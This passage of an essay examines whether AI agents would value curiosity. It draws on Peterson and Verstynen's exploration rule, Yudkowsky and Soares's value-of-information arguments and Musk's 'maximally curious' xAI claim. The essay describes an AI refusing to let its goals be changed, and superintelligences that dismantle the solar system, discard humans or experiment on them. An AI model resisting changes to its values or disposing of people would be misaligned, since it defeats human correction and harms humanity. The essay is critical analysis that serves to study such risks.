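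The value of learning, which they call E, depends on how much an observation changes the animal's memory. They also set a boredom threshold, η, and the animal stops exploring something once E falls to that level. This keeps it from spending its life on noise or useless details. A simplified version of their rule looks only at the last reward R and the last value of E:

seek reward if R ≥ E − η; otherwise, be curious

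Peterson and Verstynen tested the rule in simulations against seven other exploration strategies, using information gain for E. On most of the slot-machine problems, it matched the others or did slightly better, even though its exploration never aimed at reward. It did much better when the rewards were misleading, as in one problem where rewards declined for the first 20 steps before improving and the other strategies did little better than chance. Its performance also suffered less when the researchers had not tuned the agents' settings to the task.

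The rule has to compare coins with bits, so it needs an exchange rate. The first play of a machine with an unknown payout rate yields 0.28 bits of information. If a win counts as 1, it outweighs that information, but if the designer measures winnings in units of 100 coins, the same win counts as 0.01 and the information outweighs it. Peterson and Verstynen assume that reward and information are equally important for survival, but that assumption doesn't determine how many bits a coin is worth.

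These results give designers a practical reason to build curiosity into an agent as a terminal value, since an agent that values learning for its own sake may collect more reward. This could explain how humans came to value novelty for itself, but it doesn't imply that an agent without curiosity would acquire it. Once there is nothing left to learn, the curious agent also repeats itself, because every E eventually drops below the threshold.

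### Whether an AI would adopt curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have no need for curiosity because it could calculate the value of information. Suppose an agent has 1,000 pulls left on a pair of slot machines. The first pays 0.6 coins per pull on average. The second averages either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent considers both equally likely. If the agent stays with the first machine, it expects 600 coins. If it could first learn which average is right, it would expect 900 coins half the time and 600 otherwise, or 750 on average, so the information is worth 150 coins. With only 10 pulls left, it would be worth 1.5 coins. An agent that had to pay 5 coins for the information should buy it in the first case but not the second, and it can work this out without feeling curious.

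Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could learn what is worth investigating by generalizing from past cases in which idle investigation paid off. This is their answer to the objection that nobody can calculate the value of an unexpected discovery, such as buried treasure found by someone who dug up an odd patch of dirt out of curiosity. The mind might decide to investigate every strange squawk from the bathroom, but discolored ground only when digging takes little effort. Human curiosity follows similar rules, which evolved slowly and imperfectly. For example, people have long enjoyed the story that Thor throws lightning bolts, while students are often bored by the far more useful mathematics of how lightning works.

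They also consider whether an AI might adopt curiosity because it is enjoyable. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It could correctly predict that a curious version of itself would be happy and would never want to change back. But it would decline to change because it could also predict that this version would make fewer cubes. People would likewise refuse a pill that made them care only about titanium cubes, even though they would be glad afterwards to have taken it.

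This is a strong argument against Tyler if he means that optimizers would come to value novelty for itself. But the same argument implies that an AI that already valued discovery for itself would refuse to become a pure calculator, because the calculator would stop exploring once exploring stopped being useful. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. That seems likely only if the AI doesn't value the drive itself, an exception they partly acknowledge in a footnote.

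Whether an AI would seek novelty without being told to depends heavily on its training. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They think an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what is worth investigating, but they doubt these would closely resemble human curiosity, since there are many ways to motivate a mind to look into surprises.

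Some people might find a paperclip maximizer's work interesting. One LessWrong commenter predicted that its life would fill many very interesting books, because it would solve harder problems than we do. A mathematician on the same forum found it entirely possible that he would think a paperclip maximizer was cool. They may be right about the years it spends on research. We would probably learn a great deal from the method it discovered for harvesting stars, because we also have uses for energy. But its work would stop being interesting to us once the research ended, and it would have no reason to keep anyone alive to read about it.

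### "More interesting than not humanity"

Elon Musk wants to make an AI curious on purpose, so his proposal doesn't depend on Tyler's argument. In July 2023, according to Fortune (2023), Musk said he planned to train the models of his new company, xAI, to be "maximally curious", and predicted that such an AI would be "pro-humanity". Another Fortune (2023) article quotes his reasoning that, to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined were probably less interesting than people.

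Schmidhuber has similarly predicted in interviews that curious AIs will be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilization, at least until they fully understand them. That condition follows from his theory of interestingness, which implies that an AI would lose interest in people once it fully understood them.

Even if Musk is right about the planets, he compares humanity with the wrong alternatives. An optimizer could take the solar system apart and build something else, so to be kept, people would have to be more interesting, by the AI's own measure, than anything it could make from the same matter. The designers may not have thought of the most interesting alternative, as with the unforeseen maxima of compression progress.

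The AI might also not need to study many people. If what it learned grew with the logarithm of the number of people it studied, as information about a coin's bias grows with the number of tosses, a million people would teach it about 60% as much as eight billion. A detailed archive might be enough to answer some of its questions.

Being interesting to someone powerful can also be unpleasant. Fortune's article mentions the 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer wipes out humanity except for five people, whom it tortures for entertainment or revenge. A curious AI could treat people badly without malice. Biologists find fruit flies extremely interesting but still experiment on them, because an experimenter usually learns more by interfering with a subject than by leaving it alone.

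A more careful version of Musk's argument would rely on the AI's uncertainty about what it will want to study later. Civilization keeps producing things that nobody can predict, and once it is gone, no one can run the experiment again from the same point. A curious AI would therefore have a reason to leave people alone for now. It would also give up little energy by doing so, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. But the AI would still weigh that energy against what it expected to learn, and it would expect to learn less as its questions about people ran out. Its curiosity would therefore give people more time without guaranteeing their survival.

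Musk discussed alignment again in a 2026 interview with John Collison and Dwarkesh Patel on the podcast Cheeky Pint. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concluded that Musk no longer seems so concerned about whether humans survive, and will be satisfied if the AIs are conscious and intelligent. If that reading is fair, Musk could count the future as a success even if the AIs' curiosity protected nobody. But a conscious and intelligent AI could still spend that future fascinated by an endless list of random telephone numbers.
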